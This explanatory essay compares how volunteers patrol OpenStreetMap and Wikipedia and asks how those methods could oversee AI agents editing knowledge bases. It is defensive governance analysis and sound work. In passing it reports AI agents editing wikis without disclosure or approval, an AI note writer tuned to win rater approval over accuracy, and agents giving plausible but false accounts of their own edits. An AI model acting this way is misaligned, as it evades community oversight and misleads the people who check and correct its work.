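# Volunteer patrolling of open maps and wikis as a model for overseeing AI edits

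## How volunteers patrol open maps and wikis

OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that anyone can edit. Since 2004 volunteers have built it by surveying streets, tracing aerial photographs and typing in names. The map is stored as a database of points, lines and areas with descriptive tags, which companies and public bodies use to draw their own maps. Volunteers also write Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in more than 300 languages that anyone can edit. Its sister project, Wikidata, holds single facts, such as a city's population or a writer's date of birth, in a form that programs can read. All three are knowledge bases, meaning shared stores of text or data that people or programs consult and change. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, hosts Wikipedia and Wikidata, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation supports the map, but volunteers manage the content. Harrison points out in *Inside Wikipedia’s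 Board Elections* that Wikipedia's editors govern themselves.

A newcomer can open an account on any of these sites and make an edit that goes live moments later, without anyone approving it first. Other volunteers, called patrollers, then check recent edits and revert or report the bad ones. Reverting an edit means undoing it by restoring an earlier version from the stored history.

Open maps and wikis publish edits first and review them afterwards because of who does the work. *Defacing the map* (Ballatore, 2014), a study of vandalism on open maps, contrasts them with older cartography, in which experts worked in private and outsiders had little chance to do damage. An open project needs contributors who are not experts, but it also needs good data. Ballatore calls this tension a participation/quality dilemma, and publishing first favours participation. A small town may have a single active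 mapper and nobody nearby who could approve that mapper's work in advance. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia receives about five edits a second across all languages, so reviewing every edit before publication would need staff day and night.

Wikipedia can also stop some edits before readers see them. Filters block some, administrators can lock a page against new accounts, and some language editions use "flagged revisions", a setting that hides a new edit from readers until a patroller approves it.

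### One defacement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, someone creates an account, replaces the names of 41 streets in the town of Tarnley with obscenities, and uploads the changes with the comment "corrected names".

A changeset is a group of edits that one account uploads to OpenStreetMap together. OpenStreetMap stores the account name, the time, the comment, and the old and new versions of each edited street. Wikipedia keeps a similar record in each page's history, which lists every saved edit and the account that made it.

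Many map patrollers find bad edits with OSMCha, short for OSM Changeset Analyzer, which lets them page through changesets and flags the suspicious ones. Other tools on the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* page give a mapper a feed of newcomers in a chosen area, or send an alert when a particular object changes. The page also lists warning signs, with the caution that none of them means anything alone. Two of them, "new user" and "renaming", fit kingofmaps7. A cruder sample program on the wiki's *Vandalism* page would miss this case, because it flags changesets that add, modify or delete more than 1,000 objects, and Tarnley has only 41 streets.

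Patrollers' basic tool on Wikipedia is a running list of the latest edits, which they can filter. Wikipedia's help page on recent changes describes how to use it to find mistakes and vandalism. Editors can also keep a watchlist, which shows them new edits to pages they have chosen. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research task by Wikimedia Foundation researchers on Wikimedia Phabricator, sorts patrolling by speed. Filters act before an edit is published, programs revert some edits within seconds of publication, and people using feeds and watchlists catch others within minutes. The rest can remain for days, or in rare cases years, until an editor comes across them.

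In Tarnley, a resident who follows the newcomer feed notices the edits when she opens it on Wednesday morning. She recognises the obscenities immediately. The wiki's guidelines call for quickly reverting edits that are provably malicious, obscene or libellous, and questioning the contributor at the same time. If kingofmaps7 had instead changed Mill Street to Miller Street and made similar changes across the town, the edits would have been harder to judge because they might be corrections. Under the guidelines, she should then assume good intentions, write a polite message, wait 24 to 48 hours for an answer, and discuss the matter on a local or national mailing list before reverting anything.

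To revert the edit, she uploads a new changeset that restores the old names. If another mapper has since split one of the streets at a new roundabout, the simple tools no longer work there, and she needs a more complicated method or help. Her revert also doesn't change copies that others have already made. Ballatore recounts that university students in Afghanistan gave joke names such as "Hillbilly Hameed" to streets whose official names were missing or disputed, and that these names later appeared in Apple Maps.

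She also writes to kingofmaps7 in the changeset discussion, a public comment thread attached to the upload, but gets no answer. When the same account does the same thing to the next village on Thursday, she reports it to the Data Working Group, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's volunteer group for serious vandalism and disputes, which can block accounts. She includes links to the bad edits and a line on why they are wrong, since the group asks for both. Accounts that plainly exist to write expletives on the map aren't entitled to a warning, so the group blocks this one.

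### Sanctions on OpenStreetMap

Few cases are as clear as Tarnley. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group* page, real vandalism is relatively rare, and much of what people report as vandalism is misunderstanding. Some new users, for example, do not realise that everyone shares the map, and try to delete whatever they do not want on "their" copy. The sanctions make most sense if they are meant for users like these.

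Local mappers act first, through comments, messages and their own mailing lists. If that fails, the case goes to the Data Working Group, whose page lists 25 members from countries including New Zealand and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Ban Policy*, a member of the group usually begins with an official comment or message.

The next step is a "zero-hour" block, which stops an account from uploading until its owner has logged in to the website and read a message. FTA, a member of the group, explained this requirement to a user who had repeatedly imported data without discussion. People who map through a separate program may never look at their messages on the website, so the block forces them to visit it. The great majority of the group's blocks involve no period of exclusion, and their tone can be friendly. Clifford Snow, another member, placed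 one on a mapper near Boston who had stopped answering comments, and used it to invite the mapper to a conference in June 2025.

The next step up is a temporary block, typically of up to 96 hours, which any one member of the group can impose without consulting the others. These blocks are used to calm a dispute or allow time to investigate it. If a mapper will not engage, the group can block the account until the mapper does something specific, such as explaining where the data came from. Long-term blocks, which can last up to ten years, are for serious cases and repeat offenders. A permanent block requires consensus within the group and at least one explicit prior warning in the user's own language. The blocked person can appeal to the board of the OpenStreetMap Foundation. A ban also covers any other account the person is found to control. Another foundation policy deals with people who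 "channel hop", moving between the map, the forums and the mailing lists to evade each one's moderators.

When someone has copied data from a source with an incompatible licence, a revert leaves the copied version visible in the history. The group therefore also redacts that version, so that visitors see a notice in its place. It can also hide offensive or private text in comments.

### The Wikipedia counterparts

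Wikipedia divides the same work among more roles. New-page patrollers check new articles for hoaxes, spam, attacks on people and copyright violations. Recent-changes patrollers watch edits in real time. The Counter-Vandalism Unit, a volunteer group, trains recent-changes patrollers and tells them about new software.

Wikipedia's guide to cleaning up vandalism recommends steps similar to those in Tarnley: reverting the page, warning the editor on their talk page, and reporting an editor who continues after a final warning. English Wikipedia has four grades of warning, and the first assumes good faith. Reports go to noticeboards, public pages that administrators watch. Simple vandalism has its own board, where an administrator can deal with a report quickly, and more complicated cases go to a general incidents board.

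Administrators are editors chosen by their language edition, typically with about two-thirds support, to delete or lock pages and block users. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found that administrators take more than a million such actions a year across all languages. Some are also "CheckUsers", who can see the network addresses behind accounts, which helps them tell when one person is running several. Wikidata uses the same software as Wikipedia, with the same feeds and its own administrators.

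### What the loop depends on

None of this works without certain conditions, which twenty years of human editing have mostly supplied.

- The project keeps its full history. Andy Townsend of the Data Working Group has agreed with a description of OpenStreetMap as an "append-only database": whatever was once there is still there, and someone can bring it back.
- Reverting is cheap, or at least cheaper than doing the damage. This holds for one changeset on a quiet street and fails for large scripted edits that others have since built on. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct* has a warning that rolling such edits back can be hard or impossible.
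- Accounts persist. A warning or a ban attaches to an account, and so does a reputation, so all of them lose force if the same person can return under a new name. Patrollers call such accounts "sockpuppets" and look for patterns that give them away. They make mistakes in this: Ballatore quotes a user of WikiMapia, a commercial mapping site, who protested at a ban for supposedly being a vandal's clone.
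- There is a person at the other end who can be talked to. Every rung of the ladder below a long-term block is an attempt to start a conversation.
- Enough people are watching. In 2005 a false biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, with defamatory claims in it, stood on Wikipedia from May to September before a friend of Seigenthaler's came across it. English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010, according to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), while the number of articles, one million in 2006, passed seven million in May 2025.

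AI has already made the condition about conversation harder to meet. In July 2026, Graeme Fitzpatrick of the Data Working Group told a mapper in a public block notice, *OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*, that "walls of AI text" did not count as communicating with other mappers. The mapper had set up a documentation page and a forum post, as the rules for imports seem to require, but nobody answered questions, even the simple one of where the data came from. The volunteers who maintain the OpenStreetMap website's software have had the same problem with proposed code changes. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Tom Hughes (2026) says he is willing to work with people who use a language model as a tool, but not with an agent directly, or with a "stenographer" who copies his comments to the model and pastes back the reply.

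### Four kinds of AI edit

An AI edit is a change whose content an AI model produced. The term covers arrangements that have little in common for a patroller, and four are worth distinguishing.

The most familiar kind of AI edit is chatbot text that a person pastes in. The account belongs to a person, and the usual patrol process applies as long as that person answers for the text. Techdirt reports an influx of low-quality material of this kind on Wikipedia. The equivalent on maps is a road that software detects in aerial images and a mapper accepts or corrects. HeiGIT, a geoinformation research institute in Heidelberg, studied how OpenStreetMap's contributors talk about such roads. Contributors' recurring complaints included that mappers tag the roads poorly, so later readers cannot tell where they came from, and that local context gets lost.

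A second kind comes from an approved bot, a program that edits under its own account with the community's permission. Wikipedia's first bot appeared in 2002, and by 2013 another, Lsjbot, had created about a million short articles, so the rules for bots are much older than today's chatbots. Snow set out OpenStreetMap's version in another block message from the Data Working Group. Anyone planning an automated edit must document it, discuss it with the community, allow time for objections (typically two weeks), and run it from a separate account. People therefore do part of the checking before any edit is made, and a known operator (the person or company running the program) is responsible for the account.

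An AI agent can also edit from its own account. An agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as editing a page, without a person approving each one. Wikipedia permits bots if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported in October 2026 that agents from OpenAI had edited Wikimedia's wikis without meeting either requirement. The foundation said it "believes" OpenAI operated them. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the foundation also said the edits were not on pages general readers see and that almost all were tests. The known damage to articles is therefore slight. The difficulty of attribution matters more, since the foundation, which hosts the wikis, had to investigate to form a view about whose agents they were.

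The difference between a tool and an agent can be small. In the OpenStreetMap comment thread *Experimenting with Open Interpreter to make edits for me*, a mapper describes asking an AI program in plain English for bulk changes to the map. The program wrote and ran its own code to make them. The mapper intended to review and approve each set of changes before it went into the map. Whether such an account belongs to a person or an agent depends on whether the mapper keeps reviewing and approving the changes.

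The last case is a knowledge base that AI maintains entirely, such as a company's internal documentation that agents write and other agents consult. It may well keep a full history, and reverting may be easy. But it has no community of editors, and perhaps no reader who would notice that a page had become inaccurate.

### Why most AI edits are not vandalism

Patrollers use the word "vandalism" more strictly than most people do, to mean only deliberate damage. Wikipedia's page on avoiding the word "vandal" quotes the site's policy that "any good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia is not vandalism", even if it is misguided or disruptive. OpenStreetMap also doesn't count simple mistakes as vandalism, though patrollers may still revert them.

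Real vandals have recognisably human motives. Ballatore reviewed the incidents that contributors to OpenStreetMap and WikiMapia had reported on forums and mailing lists, and sorted them into six types by motive. Some incidents belong to more than one type.

| Type | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Boredom, or frustration with the editing tools | A first-time user deletes a river or drags points about |
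| Ideological | Political communication | WikiMapia users remove Syrian military sites during the war, in July 2012 |
| Fantasy | Humour, self-expression | A mapper adds "West Harrisburg", an imaginary town in Illinois |
| Artistic | Self-expression | A user draws a picture out of map shapes |
| Industrial | Indirect profit | A rival firm sabotages the data; Ballatore found this the least likely type |
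| Carto-spam | Direct profit | A business tags a nightclub as a tourist attraction |

The collection is biased because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and took for vandalism. Even so, someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article usually fits none of the rows, because they want to improve the article but haven't checked the paragraph. An agent on a routine task is not acting out of malice, and its operator probably isn't either. People can also use AI to produce hoaxes and spam, which are still vandalism. Ballatore adds that intent is often hard to establish even with human editors, which leaves a wide grey area between malice and incompetence.

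The distinction matters in practice because the fast remedies are for vandals. Speedy reverts, blocks without warning and Wikipedia's board for simple cases are all meant for plainly deliberate damage. When a well-meaning editor adds a plausible but false paragraph, patrollers are expected to assume good faith, write to the editor, wait a day or two and discuss the edit. That is a reasonable amount of work for a newcomer who may stay for years, but a lot of work for text that took a few seconds to produce.

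OpenStreetMap's rules give patrollers more discretion. They define vandalism as intentionally ignoring the community's editing norms, and they treat undiscussed imports and misuse of bots as bad editing that needs the same remedies as vandalism. An operator who knows the code of conduct for automated edits but runs an agent without following it would meet the definition of vandalism, even if the data were accurate. Snow told the mapper with the unapproved bot that patrollers typically revert such work even when there is nothing wrong with it. A patroller who follows this practice doesn't have to prove malice or even error, but does have to know that a program made the edit.

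## The case for patrolling AI edits after they are published

Patrollers already deal every day with edits from strangers whose motives and competence they can't judge. The simplest way to oversee AI agents would be to treat them the same way, by letting them edit, watching what they do and undoing what is wrong. The argument for this holds even if agents are unreliable, as long as their mistakes are easy to see, easy to undo and traceable to an account that someone can block.

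### Why undoing damage can cost less than preventing it

In Tarnley, kingofmaps7 had to type in 41 obscenities, and the resident undid them all with one upload. Restoring an earlier version takes about the same effort whether the damage took a minute or an evening to do. Vandals also have less reason to bother if they expect their edits to be undone soon.

When edits need approval in advance, they all have to wait for a reviewer, including the large majority that are fine. Patrollers also have to check good edits to find the bad ones, but people can use the good edits in the meantime. A correction to a quiet street takes effect even if nobody ever checks it.

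Tomas Straupis, a mapper with ten years' experience, set out a working rule in a comment on OpenStreetMap in 2016. Under this rule, patrollers undo or repair serious damage at once and message whoever caused it. They also repair minor bugs first and explain afterwards. When a change hardly matters, they start with a message and step in only if a day or so passes without an answer. Straupis put the quality of the map ahead of the mapper's understanding of what went wrong. The one exception was for users of a particular phone app, who thought they were changing their own offline maps and ignored messages from OpenStreetMap. Straupis advised reverting their changes without trying to contact them. Patrollers would presumably treat an AI agent that nobody can reach the same way.

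Agents change the comparison between the effort of vandalism and the effort of undoing it. An agent can rename 41 streets or 41,000 with almost no human effort, so the vandal's effort is no longer a factor. A program can also roll back 41,000 changes, at least until other people have built on them, so undoing the damage can stay easy. Finding the bad edits still takes a lot of work. Deterrence changes too, because an agent isn't motivated by seeing its obscenities on a map. Only its operator, who paid for the edits, might be deterred by losing them.

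Publishing first also lets people check edits using knowledge that a central reviewer wouldn't have. Mappers can compare a change with aerial images or walk down the street to check it. Someone who lives in Tarnley knows that Mill Street has never been Miller Street, while a reviewer elsewhere would have to look up the name and might use the same map to do it.

Finally, if most errors do little lasting harm, a project can start with a question instead of a ban. This keeps human newcomers who might become good mappers. When the editor is an AI agent, a polite message after ten wrong edits could lead its operator to fix a faulty instruction before the agent makes thousands more.

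### How much vandalism there is, and how long it lasts

The oldest figures for OpenStreetMap come from its record of blocked accounts. It blocked 204 users between October 2009 and July 2012, and 51 of these cases were identifiable vandalism of the map data. New members were responsible for 76.4% of the 51. Vandals deleted existing data in 43.1% of the cases, altered it in a third, and added invented data in a third (some did more than one). Mappers reverted 63% of the vandalism within 24 hours and 76.5% within 48 hours. About a dozen cases lasted longer, one of them for 29 days. A later wave of vandalism by players of the phone game Pokémon GO followed a similar pattern. Most of the vandals had registered hours earlier, and 16.5% of the features they vandalised stayed in the data for more than a week.

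The usual estimate of vandalism rates on OpenStreetMap comes from *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), a conference talk by Lukas Martinelli of Mapbox, a company that builds its maps on OpenStreetMap data. OpenStreetMap was receiving about 30,000 changesets a day. Mapbox estimated that 0.2% of them (about 60 a day) were vandalism and 2% (about 600 a day) were low-quality work. Its breakdown of individual changes also suggests that honest error is the larger problem. Per million changes, it counted 570 incorrect labels and 300 editing failures, such as points dragged by accident, compared with 50 obscene labels and 20 pieces of graffiti.

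The rate depends on what reviewers count and which changesets they check. Mapbox staff had earlier used OSMCha to review more than 23,000 changesets and judged 1,150 of them, or 5%, harmful. "Harmful" is a wider category than vandalism, and because OSMCha flags suspicious changesets, the reviewers may have seen worse ones than average.

Mapbox concluded that "OSM is eventually consistent", a database engineering term for copies that may disagree for a while but end up matching. That nearly summarizes the case for patrolling. But hundreds of millions of people looked at Mapbox's maps, and waiting for OpenStreetMap to correct itself was too slow, so the company had its own team reviewing 80,000 grouped changes a day and fixing more than 200 defects. It reported that OpenStreetMap fixed 50% of issues.

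Wikipedia has finer measurements because its software can time every revert. *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024), a Wikimedia Foundation task log, reports an analysis of more than a thousand articles related to the 2024 US election. Between January and October, editors made 142,538 edits to these articles, and 9.49% were reverted. Half of those reverts came within about an hour and a half, but a quarter took more than 19 hours. The analysts also used a model that scores how likely an edit is to be reverted. Of the 753 edits in the highest-risk group, with scores of at least 0.95, 76.76% were reverted, and half of those reverts came in under two minutes.

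Pablo (2025), in *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, repeated the exercise for two other elections that year.

| Election | Wikipedia edition | Low-quality edits | Share reverted | Median time to revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | 753 | 77% | under 2 minutes |
| EU | English | 90 | 79% | 1–2 minutes |
| EU | Spanish | 94 | 83% | 30 seconds |
| EU | Italian | 29 | 62% | 5–6 minutes |
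| India | English | 303 | 82% | 3 minutes |
| India | Hindi | 121 | 69% | 2 hours |
| India | Marathi | 36 | 64% | 1–2 hours |

The three weakest results come from editions where no bot reverted any of these edits, and Pablo suggests that this may be the reason. In the Spanish edition, one bot handled 37% of the low-quality edits, so software accounts for some of the speed that people credit to volunteers. But the English edition's bot handled only 10% of the low-quality edits in the Indian sample, so something other than that bot did most of the reverting.

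### What reversal times leave out

A median reversal time covers only the edits that somebody reverted. Suppose an agent makes 100 false edits, and patrollers revert 60 of them in under two minutes and never notice the other 40. The median reversal time is under two minutes, and it would still be under two minutes if they had reverted only 10 that quickly and missed 90. Similarly, the 51 cases of map vandalism include only those in which somebody noticed the damage and blocked the account.

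The share of risky edits that get reverted has a related weakness, though it seems like a better measure. The risk score predicts reverts, so a high revert rate among high-scoring edits partly reflects the model's accuracy. The rate provides little information about false statements that look like normal edits and get low scores. An unreverted edit is also not always a miss. Pablo looked at some from the US analysis and found that later edits had partly or completely removed their content.

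To find out what patrollers miss, someone has to read edits that nobody complained about. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) did some of this in *Editorial governance under pressure*, a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election cycle. They classified more than 1,700 edits by hand, and also used revert-risk scores and a statistical test for sudden changes in activity. Editing and revert risk both rose sharply around major political events, and both were highest on Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's. Editors responded quickly to high-risk edits, but lower-scoring problems could stay up for long periods.

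Overt misinformation was rare, at about 1% of the coded edits, or around 17, and it more often involved slanted wording than wrong facts. This is encouraging for the current patrol model, since volunteers coped with heavy pressure on some of the site's most contested pages. It is less reassuring about AI edits, because a fluent, well-meant paragraph containing a mistake would tend to be among the lower-risk problems that last.

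### AI writers and human raters on Community Notes

Volunteers already judge the work of AI systems every day in Community Notes, a large fact-checking programme run by X (formerly Twitter). Contributors propose short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other contributors rate them. Since September 2025, outside developers have also been able to connect AI programs that propose notes. X's engineers describe the arrangement in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The programme's founding principle is that users, rather than the company or an AI, decide which notes appear.

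X says that it shows a note if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". As R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains, an algorithm uses past ratings to place each rater on a hidden scale. Raters aren't asked for their politics. The algorithm puts people who usually like the same notes close together and people who usually disagree far apart. A note then needs favourable ratings from both ends of the scale to appear. If 60 raters at one end find a note helpful and nobody at the other end does, it stays hidden, even if those 60 are a majority.

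Each note ends up as helpful, not helpful or "needs more ratings". In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to count as helpful and five to count as unhelpful.

AI writers went from rare to the main source of visible Community Notes on X in about eight months. R Street, a think tank, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. By September 2026, six accounts, all belonging to X itself, wrote 55% of them (DiResta, 2026, *Briefing*).

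Raters seem to like the AI notes at least as much as the human ones. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status up to March 2026, against 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer, which had a higher success rate (13.07%) than 84.7% of human writers. The advantage may have shrunk as volume grew. DiResta puts the rate for X's own accounts at about 9%, counting notes that the accounts later deleted, which is lower than the rates of some of the most prolific human writers.

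AI notes have also added to the total. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human-written note, and 30% had no AI-written note. Human writers did well on fast-moving topics and those that need "nuanced awareness", which fits the argument about local knowledge.

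The supply of raters is more worrying. R Street's data covers 1.4 million enrolled participants and 35.5 million ratings, but DiResta found that 88% of all notes need more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years. Some of those notes have plenty of ratings, but only from one side. Many others have hardly any. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes research showing that contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched Grok, a chatbot that users can ask to check a post, though the research doesn't show that Grok caused the fall.

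X's AI writer proposed 41% of notes in June 2026, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues present this as saving volunteers' time, which is partly true because the program deletes a note once early ratings, sometimes only three, suggest it will fail. The smaller share of ratings also means that fewer people look at each AI note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found a median of 12 raters for an AI note and 23 for a human one.

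Agreement among people who usually disagree is evidence of accuracy, though not proof. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study, from before AI writers joined, that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But X trains its AI writer on what raters have found helpful before, so it learns to win approval, which depends only partly on accuracy. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out another problem, that a contributor's standing rises when their rating matches the final result, which may encourage raters to guess what the majority will think.

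The rule also blocks some notes that are right. In 2026 a claim spread on X that the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and humans and AI programs proposed notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of the notes got through. DiResta runs an AI note writer and still approves each submission by hand. Notes were also often missing before AI writers arrived. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two 2024 hurricanes and found that only 10% got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

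Unlike a wiki edit awaiting patrol, a note in Community Notes stays hidden if nobody rates it. The programme is therefore good evidence that volunteers can keep the final say over text that is mostly written by AI, but weaker evidence for publishing edits before they are checked. If agents wrote directly to a wiki and 88% of their edits never got a verdict, readers would see all of those edits.

### The patrol loop for AI agents

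Much of the patrol loop would work for agents as it is, but every part of it needs some addition.

| Part of the loop | What carries over | What agents need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Account, time, comment, old and new versions | The task, the sources used and the model version |
| Identity | A separate account with a label | A named operator, and a link between all of that operator's agents |
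| Rollback | Restoring an earlier version | Undoing a whole run, and tracing who has already used the bad data |
| Report channel | Comments and public noticeboards | A person who can stop the agent, and a route to the developer |
| Suspension | Graduated blocks on accounts | Blocks that cover an operator or a model version, and speed limits |

The change log needs the least work. Wikis and open maps store every saved version, whether a person or an AI made it. A knowledge base that keeps only the latest version of each page would need a version history before anyone could patrol it. When a person's edit to a place name looks odd, a patroller can ask the mapper where the name came from. An AI agent may have finished its run and kept nothing from it, and if restarted and asked, it may give a plausible explanation that isn't the real one. The agent's software should therefore record its sources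 and instructions when it makes the edit.

Identifying who runs AI accounts needs the most work. On Community Notes, an AI writer must have its own X account with a verified email address and phone number, and raters see purple text marking its notes as AI-generated. Yet in May 2026 Indicator still described the busiest accounts as anonymous and attributed them to hobbyists and researchers. It was not clear until that autumn, when X published its paper and code, that the company ran most of these accounts and was the largest contributor to its own programme.

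An account's reputation is also less informative when a program runs the account. Miller and colleagues note that AI writers may change over time, use several accounts, or combine several ways of writing in one account. If an operator switches to a new model, the account keeps the reputation built on the old model's edits. A useful identity record would name the operator, the developer and the model version, and show when any of them changed.

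Rollback works the same way technically, but patrollers would need to do it in larger units. If an agent misread one source and spread the error over 600 pages, patrollers need a single command that undoes that run without touching the agent's earlier good edits. Errors that other agents have already acted on are harder to fix. Another agent may have used a wrong page to write three more pages or place an order, and reverting the first page doesn't undo any of that. With a log of which programs read which version, patrollers would at least know where to look.

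Existing report channels are fine for telling other volunteers about a problem but work less well for reaching someone who can fix it. A message on an agent's talk page might get a fluent apology and no change in behaviour, much like the "walls of AI text" Fitzpatrick complained about. A report has to reach the operator, who can stop the program. If the fault lies in the model, the report should also reach the developer, since other operators' agents may be making the same mistake. OpenStreetMap's zero-hour block could be adapted fairly easily to keep the agent paused until a person logs in, reads the message and answers it.

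Suspension already works on any account, and it can be partial. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by its "hit rate", which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes except undecided ones with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 15 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided notes scores 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to the maximum of 500. Human writers instead lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five were unhelpful. A wiki could use a similar limit to slow an agent down as patrollers revert more of its edits, although an agent whose mistakes nobody noticed would keep its full speed.

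Projects also have to decide how widely a block applies. PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation's crucial spot on the frontlines of the disinformation war* (2024) describes blocks that cover either one wiki or all of them. With agents, a project also has to decide whether to block one account, everything the operator runs, or every agent built on the same model. Blocking one account does little if the operator can open another in a minute, while blocking a model shuts out operators who have done nothing wrong. Blocking the operator is probably the best default, because it reaches a person who can change how the agents behave, but it only works if the project knows who the operator is.

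## The case for control before an agent writes

The easiest time to find out who operates an agent is before it writes anything. Supporters of control in advance also object that patrolling comes too late, because someone may rely on a bad edit before anyone reverts it, and that it leaves the work to volunteers, who may gain nothing from the agent. Wikipedia's editors have tried to keep control themselves through rules on what programs and chatbots may write. The Wikimedia Foundation wants the companies behind the agents to do more.

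### How Wikipedia approves bots

Suppose an operator wants a program to update the population figures in articles on 600 towns after a census. Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, she first registers a separate account whose name shows that a program runs it, such as TownCensusBot. The account's page names her and describes the task, including how often and how fast the program will run. She then files a public request in which she states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions where other editors supported the idea. She should already be an editor in good standing, with some experience of this kind of work.

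The Bot Approvals Group, technically skilled volunteers whom the community has accepted, considers the request. A member usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes while other editors comment. If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task, and the bot can run, normally at no more than 20 edits a minute. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

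Any administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. Some bot operators also set up a page that other editors can change to switch the bot off. Operators are responsible for repairing any damage their bots cause, and they are supposed to answer questions about a bot from their own accounts rather than the bot's.

This process is attractive because volunteers make one decision about 600 edits. But that decision depends on the trial, and volunteers learn less from a trial of an AI agent than from a trial of a conventional bot, which applies the same rule to every town. An agent might read 50 census tables correctly and misread the next because the columns are in a different order. Suppose the agent gets 6% of towns wrong. It would have about a 4.5% chance of completing a 50-town trial without an error (0.94 to the power of 50), and it would then put wrong figures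 into about 33 of the remaining 550 articles. This calculation assumes that the later towns resemble the trial ones and that the operator keeps the same model, but she might replace it the following month.

The policy's existing limits would rule out most writing by agents anyway. Unsupervised bots shouldn't make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because a programmer can't foresee every case in which the "mistake" is correct, such as a misspelling inside a quotation. A community with this rule is unlikely to let a program write paragraphs unsupervised. Exceptions to the rule need strong evidence or explicit community agreement.

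Once a bot is approved, Wikipedia's list of recent changes also hides its edits by default, so that thousands of routine changes don't bury everything else. That makes sense for a program that has proved itself on a narrow task. Hiding an agent's edits would remove much of the patrolling, even though a trial is a weaker guarantee of how an agent will behave later. A sensible approval process for agents would let them edit but keep their edits visible to patrollers.

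Critics of approval usually complain that it is slow. A request stays open while people comment, and OpenStreetMap's equivalent process typically allows two weeks for objections, according to Snow. That is a minor delay for an operator planning 600 edits, but an operator who wants an agent to correct a single wrong date faces an absurd wait and may well skip the process or give up. Wikipedia's group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks quickly, especially for operators it trusts, and the policy allows a very small number of test edits on test pages without approval. Neither provision helps much with an agent that decides for itself what needs fixing, because its operator can't state the task precisely in advance.

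### English Wikipedia's rule against AI text

The bot process doesn't cover a person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article by hand. For a time, English Wikipedia's guideline only barred people from using AI to generate new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that many editors regarded this guideline as a placeholder.

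On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a broader rule. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The first version called these improvements "refinements", but a week later the wording was the narrower "basic copyedits", as Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, though according to Quartz they must know the source language well enough to check the result.

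In both exceptions the person already has a text to compare with the model's output, either their own draft or the foreign-language article. Checking a new paragraph takes more work, because the person has to find and read a source for every claim. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in unchecked text breaks that contract, even if most of the text is right.

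Most editors wanted some kind of policy, but earlier proposals had failed because editors couldn't agree on the wording. Vucense quotes a comment in which Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and proposed the successful version, blamed the attempt to settle a large and complicated subject all at once. Lebleu's version is only a few sentences long. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and fix AI text, helped draft it.

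Editors' workload had also grown. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports to administrators were increasingly about AI and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Editors had already adopted a faster way to delete AI-written articles, and in early March a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several more. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

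The vote was lopsided, but reports of the count differ. Futurism gives it as 40 to 2 and Vucense as 44 to 2, while Adair mentions a discussion involving more than 40 editors. A month earlier, the German edition had held a much larger and closer vote, with 208 editors for a ban and 108 against, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The German ban also covers discussion pages, and editors who repeatedly break it can lose their accounts permanently.

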